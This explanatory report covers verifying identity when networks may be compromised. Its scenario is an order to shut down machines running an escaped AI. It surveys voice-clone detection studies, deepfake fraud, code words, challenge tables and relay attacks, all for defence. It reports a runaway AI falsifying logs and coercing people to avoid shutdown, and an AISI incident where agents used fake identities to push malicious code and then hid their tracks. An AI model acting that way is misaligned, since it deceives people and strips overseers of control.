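# Communicating and verifying identity when ordinary digital networks cannot be trusted

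## The problem and the basic terms

People usually identify each other by a caller's number, a known email address or a familiar voice. These signs are unreliable when an attacker controls the network or can imitate the people on it. Anyone who still has to give or receive instructions then needs an out-of-band channel, meaning a way of communicating that shares no equipment, accounts or operators with the channel that may be compromised. They also need a proof of identity that the attacker cannot forge. Armies and diplomats have long faced this problem. A newer worry is that the attacker could be a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

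### An order by telephone

Suppose the night operator of a data centre answers the phone. The caller sounds like the security director of the AI company that rents the centre's machines, and he tells her to shut them down at once because a model has escaped its controls. She has spoken with the director many times and recognises the voice, but she also has reason to think that someone has broken into the phone network.

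In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) list six escalating responses to a runaway AI system. The fourth is a shutdown by the data centre's operator, which comes after the developer's own attempts and before anyone forces the site off the internet or the power grid. They expect this step to fail if the operator is "unwilling, unreachable, or compromised". An honest, reachable operator would be little more help without a way to tell a genuine order from a false one.

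Urgent orders to data centres already exist in a milder form. In October 2026 a US emergency order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to their back-up supplies (Combs, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026). A stalled bill in Congress, the Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security authority to shut off AI systems (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch*, 2026). Under such a law the caller might be an official the operator has never met. A familiar voice is also weak evidence of identity, now that scammers have cloned a sheriff's voice (Cole, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, 2026).

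The operator's difficulty involves three distinct goals. Availability means that a message gets through when someone needs it. Authentication means checking that a message comes from the person it claims to come from and that nobody has altered it. Confidentiality means keeping its content from outsiders. A channel can provide either of the last two without the other, as Maurer and Schmid show with everyday examples in *A Calculus for Secure Channel Establishment in Open Networks*. A locked mailbox provides confidentiality without authentication, because anyone can drop in a letter but only the keyholder can read it. A notice board behind locked glass provides authentication without confidentiality, because only the keyholder can post on it but everyone can read it.

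For the operator, authentication usually matters most. If the line is dead, she knows it and can fall back on a standing instruction. If an outsider overhears a genuine order, it gains some warning, which could matter a good deal if it is an AI able to copy itself elsewhere, but the order is still valid. If she obeys a forgery, the attacker controls the data centre, and could have her switch off machines that the defenders need or cancel a true order with a false all-clear. Confidentiality also depends on authentication, since encryption doesn't protect a message sent to an impostor. For most emergency instructions, forgery does more harm than eavesdropping, though there are exceptions, such as the place and time of a secret meeting.

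### The attacker

Cryptographers' standard model of a hostile network goes back to *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983). The attacker in this model obtains every message that passes through the network and can delete, alter or invent messages. It can also start a conversation with any user, and any user may start one with it. The only things it cannot do are break the cipher itself and tamper with the directory where users look up each other's keys.

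That is enough to defeat schemes that look sound. In one of their examples, a sender encrypts a message so that only the receiver can read it, and writes the sender's name on the outside. To confirm receipt, the receiver encrypts the same message for whoever is named on the outside and sends it back. The attacker intercepts the original message, replaces the sender's name with its own and sends it on. The receiver then encrypts the secret for the attacker and returns it. Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part fixes this. Although another layer of encryption sounds like an improvement, adding one to the fixed version makes it breakable again. People who improvise a scheme in an emergency are unlikely to notice such a flaw.

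A misaligned AI can work on more people at once than a human intruder can, and imitate someone they know more convincingly, though in theory it adds nothing to this attacker, which already has every power over messages. A human intruder has to choose whom to listen to and find someone who can talk like the director. Brian Long, whose company sells training against AI fraud, told AFP that one man with a keyboard "can make an infinite number of attackers" (The Straits Times, *‘20 minutes of terror’*). Long has a commercial interest in this claim, but an increase in attackers is plausible. An AI can also imitate someone live, during a conversation that the victim is steering.

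An attacker may also know everyone's past messages. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state, recorded phone calls of "very senior" American political figures, according to an official quoted in ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. A spy agency needs analysts to get through such recordings, but an AI that could search all of them during a call might correctly answer a question about what two people discussed last spring. In 1994, Maurer and Schmid could list an ordinary phone line with reliable speaker identification among their authentic channels. Anyone relying on that assumption now should first check how much of it still holds, using evidence on voices and faces.

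### Four cases of compromise

An attacker rarely has all of these powers, and the same method may be excessive in one emergency and useless in another. Four cases cover the range of situations.

In Case 1, the only problem is availability. The networks are down, for example because an ice storm has cut the power to the phone towers around the data centre. The director cannot reach the operator, but nobody is impersonating him, so a note carried by a colleague she knows would be enough.

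In Case 2 an intruder reads and writes on one organisation's systems. ITPro reported that in late 2025 investigators found signs that Salt Typhoon had got into email accounts of staff on several US House committees, although it was unclear how much mail the group had read. Colgan and colleagues describe a worse version, in which an AI agent sends falsified logs to the firm that runs it, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The organisation then can't safely discuss the intrusion by email or internal chat, but a phone call between people on outside carriers is still out-of-band.

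In Case 3, public networks are hostile and the attacker can imitate anyone on them live. Salt Typhoon breached at least nine large US telephone and broadband companies and targeted the phones of leading politicians (Gallagher, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, 2026). In Mexico, the authorities arrested members of a network on suspicion of extorting money with cloned voices of judges, governors and presidency staff (Jamaica Observer, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices*, 2026). Neither incident is a full Case 3, because the known purpose of the first was spying and the suspects in the second needed no control of the network. An attacker with both capabilities would defeat the common advice to hang up and call back on a known number (TechRadar, *‘It 100% sounded just like her’*). They could redirect the call inside the carrier and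 answer it in the cloned voice.

In Case 4 personal devices are also compromised, and the attacker has deceived or recruited some of the people. The example has to be hypothetical. The operator looks up the director's number on a phone that the attacker controls, and the shift manager who vouches for the caller believes a false story or has taken money. Such failures would seldom coincide by chance, but Colgan and colleagues argue that an adversarial system would try to cause several of them together. They also argue that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

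People may not know which case they are in. Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell spent months asking AT&T and Verizon for documents to show that their networks were now secure, but did not get them. TelecomTV's *Telcos targeted by threat actor ‘sleeper cells’* summarises a backdoor in telecom systems, described by the security company Rapid7, that opens no visible connection and activates only when a specially made packet arrives. It is therefore sensible to plan for Case 3 before there is proof of it.

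### Why two parties cannot start from nothing

Once the operator and the director suspect trouble, they could try to set up a secret code. The usual tool for agreeing on a secret over an open line is the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both sides use two public numbers, a prime *p* and a base *g*. The operator picks a secret number *a* and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The director picks a secret number *b* and sends g^b mod p. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, mod p, and both get g^(ab) mod p, which becomes their key.

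This example uses invented numbers that are far too small for real use. Let p be 23 and g be 5. The operator chooses 4, and the director chooses 3.

- The operator sends 5^4 mod 23 = 4.
- The director sends 5^3 mod 23 = 10.
- The operator computes 10^4 mod 23 = 18, and the director computes 4^3 mod 23 = 18.

At realistic sizes, someone who only listens cannot practically compute the key from the numbers on the line, but an attacker who can replace messages can set up a separate key with each side. The attacker picks its own secret, say 6, stops both messages and sends each side 5^6 mod 23 = 8. The operator then computes the key 8^4 mod 23 = 2, and the director computes 8^3 mod 23 = 6. The attacker can compute both keys from the messages it stopped, since 4^6 mod 23 = 2 and 10^6 mod 23 = 6.

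From then on, as *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019) explains, the attacker decrypts each message with one key, reads or changes it, and re-encrypts it with the other. The director writes "shut down", but the operator reads "false alarm, carry on". The ciphers still work correctly, and neither person sees an error.

They would catch the trick if they could compare their keys, since one holds 2 and the other 6. But the attacker can rewrite any comparison sent over the same network, and if they read the numbers aloud, it can imitate each voice to the other. The same problem arises in any exchange where the director holds nothing that the attacker lacks. Whatever the director could compute and send, the attacker could too, using its own random numbers, and the operator would receive the same sort of conversation either way. In *Secure Computation Without Authentication*, Barak,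 Canetti and colleagues (2007) showed that some meaningful guarantees remain even when the attacker can alter every message undetected, though not the level of security that authenticated channels allow.

Quantum key distribution still requires the two parties to authenticate each other. It lets them create a key so that eavesdropping leaves traces, but an attacker can block the link and run the procedure separately with each of them. *Quantum Key Distribution* (2011) describes this attack and the defence, a short key the parties already share. *Quantum cryptography*, a comparison with older methods, also treats an authentic channel as a requirement of every such protocol.

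Maurer and Schmid turned the point into a general principle. In their notation, a channel is authentic if only one known person can use its sending end, and confidential if only one known person can use its receiving end. They mark each exclusive end with a dot. Cryptography can carry the dots over from an earlier channel to a later, insecure one, but in their view it cannot create a dot or move it from one person to another. Two people can therefore get a channel secure in both directions only if each of them earlier had exclusive use of one end of some channel between them. A visit by a trusted courier meets this condition, as do two authentic messages, one in each direction.

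They adopted the no-creation rule as an axiom, acknowledging that it appears impossible to prove. The result also assumes that insecure messages keep arriving. If an attacker deletes every message, cryptography cannot help, and the only remedy is another channel.

The earlier channel that this condition requires can be very narrow. *The Ephemeral Pairing Problem* (2008) gives the example of a small number that one device displays and a person types into another. A suitable protocol can use that number to build a much longer secret. The channel can also run through other people. A colleague who has met both the operator and the director can pass on their keys if they trust her, though a chain of such introductions is only as reliable as its least reliable member. The limit applies fully only to an attacker who controls every path. Maurer and Schmid suggest splitting a secret into pieces and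 sending them through accounts on different machines, which works if the attacker cannot collect all the pieces.

But the operator at her phone in the middle of the night has none of this unless someone arranged it earlier. *Considerations on Quantum-Based Methods for Communication Security* (2018) ends up proposing a remedy that doesn't use quantum physics, in which people visit in person, prove who they are, and take away a password or a drive with 4 terabytes of random bits. They have to do this while they can still meet or still have a channel they trust.

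### Shared secrets, public keys and signatures

The information people exchange in advance can take two main forms. One is a shared secret, which is a word, table or number known only to the parties. They can use it for challenge and reply, in which one party sends an unpredictable prompt and only a holder of the secret can give the right answer. They can also use it to make an authentication tag, a short number calculated from a message and the secret and sent with the message.

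Encrypting the message does not replace the tag. With some ciphers, an attacker can flip a chosen bit without being able to read the message. In the usual computer coding of text, the digits 2 and 3 differ by one bit, so an attacker could change an encrypted order to shut down hall 2 into an order to shut down hall 3.

Shared secrets are simple enough to use on paper, but either holder can produce whatever the other can. A tag therefore can't prove to a third person which of them made it, and a thief who steals the operator's copy of the secret can impersonate the director. Large groups also need many secrets. If every pair needs its own, 10 people need 45 and 50 people need 1,225.

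Public-key cryptography gives each person a pair of keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the director's public key, and only his private key will decrypt it. Encryption alone doesn't show who sent the message. For that, the sender adds a digital signature, which only the holder of the sender's private key can produce and anyone with the public key can check. One signed order can therefore go to fifty data centres, and because they need only the public key to check it, a thief who robs one of them still can't forge another order.

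The public key need not be secret, but anyone relying on it must have the right one. An attacker who can substitute its own key for the director's can sign as the director. Dolev and Yao ruled out this attack by assuming a tamper-proof directory of public keys. People guard against substitution by comparing a key fingerprint, a short string computed from the key, over a channel that the attacker cannot alter.

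An attacker can misuse a valid proof of identity by replaying or relaying it. In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine message, perhaps a signed "resume operations" from last March, and sends it again later. Including a date, a running number or a fresh challenge in the signed text prevents this. In a relay attack, the attacker phones the operator posing as the director, and phones the director posing as the operator. The attacker passes the operator's challenge to the director and the director's correct reply back to the operator, then gives the operator a false order. This works if the reply covers only the challenge. A tag calculated over the order itself prevents it, because the director's tag will not match the attacker's order.

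## How far a voice, a face or shared memories can identify someone

Most people have not exchanged secrets with those they might need to hear from in an emergency, so they rely on recognising a voice on the phone, a face on a video call, the way a colleague writes, or an answer that only the right person should know. Two rates measure how well they do this. The hit rate is the share of fakes that people spot, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine people they mistake for fakes. A low hit rate leads the data-centre operator to obey an impostor, while a high false-alarm rate leads her to ignore the real director and leave the AI running.

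### Voices

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) cites three earlier experiments in which listeners correctly judged whether a voice was real or cloned 70% to 80% of the time, but none used the best commercial tools. The researchers ran a new test using ElevenLabs, which clones voices for as little as $5 a month, to clone the voices of 220 speakers from two recorded answers each. Three hundred listeners then heard clips one at a time, half of them cloned, and said whether each was real.

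For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) gave the same voice-cloning service about four minutes of speech per person. Fifty British listeners judged 40 clones and 40 real voices. Another fifty judged a set that also included AI voices not modelled on any specific person.

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) has by far the largest sample, 4,100 US adults, who were given a recording or a transcript of a scam call. The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, gives the detection rates.

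| Experiment | Participants | AI voices identified as AI | Human voices not recognised as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 60.8% | 32.6% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 42% | 38% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in the mixed set | 50 | 30% | 28% |
| *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* | 4,100, including readers of transcripts | 70.3% | 54% to 76% |

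The participants in the scam study caught the most AI voices, but they also failed to accept most of the human ones. They seem to have suspected everybody, which is a natural response to a scam script. The 70.3% figure is uncertain because a breakdown in the same summary gives 54.4% for people who never use AI and 51.2% for frequent users, with no explanation of why both are lower.

At these rates, the operator learns little from a voice that sounds real. Suppose she starts out thinking the call is equally likely to be genuine or cloned. With the rates from Barrington and colleagues, a genuine voice sounds real to her 67.4% of the time and a clone 39.2%. If the voice sounds real, her confidence that the call is genuine should rise from 50% to 67.4 / (67.4 + 39.2), or about 63%. With the rates from the first experiment by Lavan and colleagues, it should rise to about 52%.

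On a real call, she would be asking whether the speaker is the director, and might not consider that the voice could be artificial. Barrington and colleagues had another 304 people listen to pairs of clips and say whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. The median listener judged a clone and its original to be the same person in 83% of pairs, but made that mistake in only 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices. Listeners can evidently tell similar voices apart, but the clones reproduce most of the features they rely on.

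The operator has some advantages over these listeners. The clips averaged about five seconds, and people judged longer clips and unscripted clips more accurately. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and hesitations from the real recordings, which may have made them sound less human. The operator also knows the director, while the listeners were judging strangers.

The little evidence on familiar voices is not encouraging, though. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that listeners who knew a professor recognised a clone of his or her voice correctly in only 37% of cases. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) reports on staged scam calls between seven pairs of relatives or friends, which used the other person's cloned voice and trusted number. The calls were highly persuasive. Fourteen participants are too few to estimate a success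 rate, but of all these studies, this one is the closest to a real attack.

Listening for telltale signs doesn't help much either. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard 16 short scam openings and relied on pauses, filler words and emotion to judge whether each speaker was human or AI. The researchers had written the same pauses and "uh"s into the human and AI scripts. Participants were right only 37.5% of the time, often with moderate to high confidence. The study had too few listeners and human speakers (only two) to establish that people do worse than guessing, but it illustrates why these signs are unsafe to rely on.

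Results conflict on whether training helps people detect deepfake voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites one study in which training sessions improved detection. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech but did not improve their answers.

Even if people could always detect an AI voice, a convincing story could still persuade them. Heiding and colleagues also asked their participants whether they would do what the caller wanted. In the most effective scenario, a cloned voice played a sister in distress, and 36.1% said that they would comply or were unsure. The average over all AI scam calls was 16.5%. The figure for a donation appeal in a human voice was 32.6%, and persuasiveness predicted compliance better than how human the caller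 sounded. Participants only reported what they would do, and none of them heard their own sister's voice, so the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower.

The same researchers think the present danger comes more from cheap automation than from superhuman persuasion. They estimate that a human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while the better AI models would earn $1 to $3 an hour before development costs. That is a poor income for a criminal, but an attacker who wants to stop a shutdown doesn't need to profit.

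### Faces and live video

Adding a picture may help less than expected, even though an attacker then has two things to fake. A blind operator cannot use it, and one participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people, worried that this leaves them relying on voice, the channel most exposed to AI. The evidence on how well sighted people detect fake images is older and more mixed than the evidence on voices. Barrington and colleagues review experiments in which people could not tell AI portraits from photographs at all. With video, some studies found performance barely above chance, while another found at least 80% accuracy for political speeches, whose speakers most viewers already knew well.

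None of this shows how well people detect fakes on a live call with current software. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026) gives a newer figure from Veriff, which sells identity checks and so benefits from alarm about deepfakes. In one of Veriff's tests, 70% of people took a deepfake video of a woman for real. They looked at skin, hair and teeth, which AI increasingly gets right. Some people ask a caller to turn sideways or pass a hand across the face, hoping to break the software's tracking. But this only exposes software with that flaw, so a caller who passes may still be a fake made with a newer version.

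Several familiar faces on a video call are no safer than one, because they all arrive through the same channel. In Hong Kong in 2024, a finance employee transferred over $25 million to scammers after joining a video call that appeared to include the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues, according to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026). The colleagues seemed to confirm each other's identities.

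US prosecutors have described a more elaborate version. In November 2026 they unsealed charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from businesses between July 2024 and February 2026. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* sets out the steps in the indictment:

1. The group picked out accounting staff who could approve large transfers.
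2. It sent them a message in the chief executive's name through an electronic signature service, describing a confidential deal and asking them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.
3. It arranged a phone or video call, on which AI reproduced the executive's voice and sometimes his image.
4. The false executive referred the employee to a lawyer at an international firm. The lawyer existed, but the person on the line was another member of the group.
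5. The false lawyer stressed secrecy and gave the details of the account to pay.

Involving the lawyer was clever because an employee who looked him up would have found a real person at a real firm, and could feel that someone independent had confirmed the deal. But the suspected impostor had chosen the lawyer and arranged the contact. The secrecy also kept out colleagues who might have objected. Help Net Security mentions a handwritten script with lines to discourage victims from discussing the calls at work.

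In one attempt, an employee of a New York investment bank was deceived into authorising a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office, which had not been on the call, stopped the transfer before the money left. A data centre could similarly require a second person, whom the caller does not choose, to approve any shutdown or restart. In Case 3, this person would still need a trustworthy way to reach the director.

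The scale of such fraud is hard to establish. The six thefts that prosecutors itemised come to about $32 million, a quarter of the total they allege. NASA Federal Credit Union's *That Voice on the Phone May Not Be Who You Think* cites an FBI figure of nearly $893 million in reported losses from AI-related complaints in 2025, which covers fake profiles and manipulated video as well as cloned voices. In a survey by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, 41% of corporate security chiefs reported a deepfake incident on an employee's audio call in the past year, and 36% on a video call. Veriff claims a 300% rise in deepfake-related fraud attempts against businesses this year. Gartner and Veriff both have a commercial interest in the subject, and security staff can report only the attempts they noticed.

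Public knowledge of deepfakes also makes people more likely to mistake something genuine for a fake. When a genuine photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed appeared amid rumours of his death, some internet users suggested it was manipulated, CBS News reported. An attacker could exploit this doubt without faking anything, by warning the operator that someone impersonating the director is about to call.

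### Automatic detectors

Software could check whether a voice is real instead of a person, but Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection techniques do not operate during a call. They are also not always better than people. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which several detection models mistook genuine speech for fake more often than human listeners did, and missed some robotic clips that people caught.

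A synthetic-voice detector learns the traces that existing generators leave in the sound, so it tends to lose accuracy when a new generator leaves different ones. Poor audio also tends to reduce accuracy. An ordinary phone line, for example, removes some of the traces by cutting off the high frequencies and compressing the rest. Another approach is to have voice generators put a hidden mark in everything they produce, but an attacker can use a generator that doesn't.

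Even a good detector of fake voices can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls. If it screens 1,000 calls and one is fake, it will probably catch the fake but also flag about 50 genuine calls. An alarm is more likely to be correct if the call already looked suspicious. But a capable attacker could obtain the detector and adjust the fake voice until it passes, so the operator can treat an alarm as a reason to check further, but not the absence of one as proof of identity.

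### Writing style and invented people

Written messages give the reader even less to go on. Participants in the study by Heiding and colleagues who read transcripts detected AI with 53% accuracy, little better than guessing. There is little controlled evidence on whether readers can tell that a message came from a particular person, which the study did not test. Still, an intruder in Case 2 may have years of the director's sent mail, and a language model needs far less than that to imitate greetings, jokes and habitual mistakes. Many important messages, such as non-disclosure agreements, also have no personal style to recognise.

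An attacker can also invent people instead of copying them. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described AI agents doing this during one of its evaluations. The agents had a cyber security challenge to solve and open access to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

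The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. Recognition could not have helped them, because the fake contributors resembled nobody they knew. They succeeded by judging the code on its merits, regardless of how many people seemed to want it.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty task description made the challenge appear unsolvable by permitted means. It is also unclear how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The incident shows that an AI system can attempt this sort of deception on its own initiative, but not how often one would do so elsewhere.

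### Questions about shared experience

Asking about a shared memory is better than relying on recognition, because the caller has to know something as well as sound right. In 2024 a Ferrari executive received messages and then a phone call, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive grew suspicious and asked which book Vigna had recently recommended. TechRadar reports that the caller couldn't answer, and the attempt failed. The impostor could evidently imitate Vigna well but had no access to what he had told people, so the book worked as an improvised shared secret.

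An attacker who had read both people's messages might have answered at once, because the messages could have included the recommendation, a thank-you note or a bookshop's receipt. Even if Vigna had mentioned the book only in person, the attacker could have imitated the executive's voice, phoned him and asked him to repeat the title. This is a relay attack, and it works for any question the real person is willing to answer. Criminals already use personal details on a smaller scale. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* described an attack on her boyfriend that combined coordinated calls and texts with information from data breaches.

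Guessing is also a risk when an attacker can try many people. Suppose, for illustration, that a question has 20 equally plausible answers. An impostor who calls one person has a 5% chance of guessing correctly. If the impostor asks 50 people for the same kind of favour, the chance of guessing correctly at least once is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Two unrelated questions of this kind reduce it to about 12%. Few real questions are this hard to guess. If the question is which book someone recommended, for example, some books are much more likely than others.

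The memories that remain usable are from in-person meetings with no phone or other microphone within range. Neither person must have mentioned them since in a message, on a call or to a digital assistant, and no photograph, payment or calendar entry must reveal them. Ideally nobody else was present, because an attacker in Case 4 may have deceived or recruited the third person. The answer should also be specific and hard to guess. For example, the nickname that the operator and the director gave a noisy pump on a site visit would be suitable if they never wrote it down, but the name of the restaurant where they had lunch would not.

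Few pairs of colleagues have many such memories, and they can't safely reuse one after mentioning it on a line that the attacker can hear. The real director may also have forgotten the pump, especially at three in the morning, so the operator couldn't be sure that a wrong answer came from an impostor. Both problems arise because nobody chose the memory for this purpose. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no immediate defence except code words agreed in advance, which one family in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* had already adopted.

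## Agreeing on spoken code words and challenge-and-reply tables

A code word is a shared memory that people create on purpose, so they can keep it out of messages and photographs. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase. In *AI ‘voice cloning’ scams are on the rise*, Duffy suggests code words for co-workers too, and says only a small group should know the word.

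### Choosing a code word

The safest way to choose the word is at random. Word lists made for choosing passwords with dice often have 7,776 entries, one for each possible result of five rolls of a die (6^5). An impostor with a single guess then has a 1 in 7,776 chance of being right.

Suppose instead that a family uses its dog's name, and that the dog has one of 50 equally common names (an invented figure). A single guess has a 1 in 50 chance of being right, which is poor protection against an impostor who tries many families. Many impostors could learn the name without guessing, since people post pictures of their dogs.

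These odds apply only if the caller gets one guess and no hints. An operator who says "no, it's the other one, the vegetable" has made the word much easier to guess. Rolling again also makes sense if the word sounds like another one or often comes up in conversation.

A code word, like a shared memory, is no longer safe to use once anyone has spoken it on a line that might be monitored, even if the call was genuine. And if a whole team shares the word, it shows only that the caller belongs to the team or has spoken to someone who does.

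A numbered list of words, each used once and then crossed out, stops an eavesdropper from reusing a word the operator has already accepted. If a failed call puts the two lists out of step, the operator can accept a later word than she expected, but never an earlier one. However, an attacker who cuts the director off just after he says word 7, before the operator hears it, can use that word because she will still accept it. She can prevent this by asking for a reply that the director could not have given before she asked.

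### Challenge and reply

For a challenge and reply, both people need a copy of the same table of random letters. The small table below is only an illustration, and nobody should use a table that has appeared in print.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | O | P | N | J | G | M |
| **B** | U | A | R | M | G | Y |
| **C** | C | T | T | R | N | X |
| **D** | K | G | U | X | S | H |
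| **E** | X | H | M | G | C | K |
| **F** | I | C | D | W | Z | I |

The director calls, and the operator picks a row and a column at random from their shared table. She says "authenticate Bravo, Delta", using the radio spelling alphabet so that he does not mistake B for D on a bad line. He looks along row B to column D and replies "Mike". Each cell can hold any of the 26 letters, so an impostor without the table has a 1 in 26 chance of guessing correctly. If she then asks for "Echo, Bravo", the reply is "Hotel", and the chance of guessing both is 1 in 676 (26 × 26).

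Allowing another attempt after a wrong answer weakens the check. An impostor who gets three attempts at a single letter has an 11% chance of getting one right. If the operator wants to allow for a slip of the finger, she can issue new challenges and require two correct replies in a row.

The letters must be independent of each other, so that someone who overhears one learns nothing about the rest. Drawing lettered tiles from a bag achieves this if each tile goes back in before the next draw. A full table with 26 rows and 26 columns has 676 cells.

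### Military versions

Armies have used such tables on voice radio for decades. *Authentication Table*, from a US Army training course, gives an example in which the challenge "Charlie, X-ray" has the reply "India". The US military's DRYAD system uses a paper sheet with 25 rows labelled A to Y, each containing the letters A to Y in a different random order. For the challenge "Alpha, Bravo", the radio operator finds the B in row A and replies with the letter directly below it. An impostor has about a 1 in 25 chance of guessing the reply, or 1 in 625 over two rounds. The sheet can also encrypt short numbers, such as map coordinates.

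Each use of a DRYAD sheet reveals a little about its contents. Because each row contains each letter only once, an eavesdropper who hears "Yankee" in reply to "Alpha, Bravo" can rule out Yankee for every other challenge that begins with Alpha. The army limits how much an eavesdropper can learn by replacing the sheet often, for example every six hours. The British equivalent, BATCO, came into use in the early 1980s, and units typically changed its sheets daily.

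US Army rules also specify when to authenticate. *Preventive Electronic Counter-Countermeasures Techniques*, a chapter of a field manual, lists ten situations that call for it on radios without secure speech. They include suspecting that the enemy is on the network, giving an order that affects the tactical situation, reporting contact with the enemy and transmitting after a long silence. A data centre could copy most of this list. Its operators would then not have to decide whether a caller seems suspicious, because any order to shut down or restart the machines would require a check.

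When the receiver cannot answer, for instance because she must keep radio silence, the army uses a prepared series of two-letter groups. The sender ends the message with the next unused group, as in "authentication is Hotel Foxtrot", and everyone on the network crosses it out. This method has the same weakness as the numbered list of words, so it is a substitute for when a challenge is impossible.

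### Replayed replies and callers who ask first

A table stops simple replay only if people cross out the cells they have used. If an attacker has overheard 10 replies from the small table and the operator still picks from all 36 cells, the attacker has a 28% chance of already knowing the next answer. With 676 cells the chance is 1.5%, but crossing out used cells easily avoids even that. Operators can spot a replay attempt when a caller offers a reply nobody asked for or wants to use a challenge that is already crossed out.

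*Protocols*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes an early prepayment electricity meter with the same flaw. The meter checked only that each code differed from the previous one, so a customer could buy two cheap codes and enter them alternately for ever.

An attacker can also collect replies by asking for them. It phones the director in the operator's voice and says that, after some strange calls, she needs him to authenticate. If he has only a code word, he reveals it at once. If he has a table, he reveals one cell with each challenge he answers, and the operator's copy does not show those cells as used. The warning sign is an incoming call in which the caller asks for proof of identity and has little other reason to call.

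A bolder impostor can repeat the operator's own challenge back to her. When she asks him for Bravo, Delta, he tells her to go first and asks her for Bravo, Delta. If she answers "Mike", he can give the same answer. Cryptographers call this a reflection attack. It also works through a third person. In an example from *Protocols*, an enemy bomber receives a challenge from a fighter, forwards it to the fighter's wingman and returns the wingman's reply. The remedy in *Analysing and attacking security protocols* is to include the identity of the person being challenged in the challenge. With paper tables, the simplest equivalent is to use separate tables for the director's replies and the operator's.

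Under the army's rule for voice radio, the person who receives a call always makes the first challenge. A caller who wants to prove his identity says he is ready to authenticate and waits for the challenge. The rule protects both the operator and the director from strangers who phone to collect replies.

Answering a challenge can give an attacker information. According to *Protocols*, the Allies learned from decrypted messages in January 1944 that German forces were tracking bombers at twice normal radar range by sending challenges to the bombers' identification equipment and listening for the replies. A person who answers a challenge similarly reveals that he is reachable and has a table.

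Once the director has answered, he should challenge the operator in turn. Otherwise an impostor at the data centre's end could take his order, assure him that the machines are off and leave them running.

### How a relay attack works and how to stop it

Even a check in both directions does not stop an attacker who passes the challenges along. Suppose the director phones to order a shutdown, and the attacker controls the network.

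1. The attacker intercepts the call and answers in the operator's voice. Meanwhile it phones the real operator in the director's voice.
2. It tells her that she may hear rumours of an escaped model, that they are false and that the machines must keep running.
3. She correctly insists on a check and asks for Delta, Alpha.
4. The attacker asks the director for Delta, Alpha. He placed the call, so he expects a challenge, and he answers "Kilo".
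5. The attacker repeats "Kilo" to the operator, who finds that it matches her table.
6. The director challenges the operator, and the attacker passes on that challenge and her reply in the same way.

Both hang up satisfied. The director believes the machines are being shut down, while the operator has a correctly authenticated instruction to keep them on. Every reply was correct, so nobody discovers the attack until the two compare what they said or someone notices that the machines are still running.

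The best-known story of such an attack is doubtful. *Protocols* recounts a South African air force officer's claim that in the late 1980s Cuban jets crossed his country's air defences by relaying the challenges to South African bombers over Angola and returning the bombers' replies. A former officer of a South African communications security agency disputed this, saying that the equipment did not yet use cryptography and was always off over enemy territory. Car theft provides firmer evidence. Thieves hold one radio relay near a house and another near the car, so that the car detects the owner's key as if it were close by. According to *Protocols*, fake banking sites are also widely used to pass a bank's challenge to a customer and the customer's answer back to the bank.

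A time limit on replies doesn't help much when the attacker is software. US Army operators wait no more than 15 seconds for a reply before issuing a new challenge. A person relaying the messages might struggle to meet that limit, but a program could repeat one letter in another voice almost immediately.

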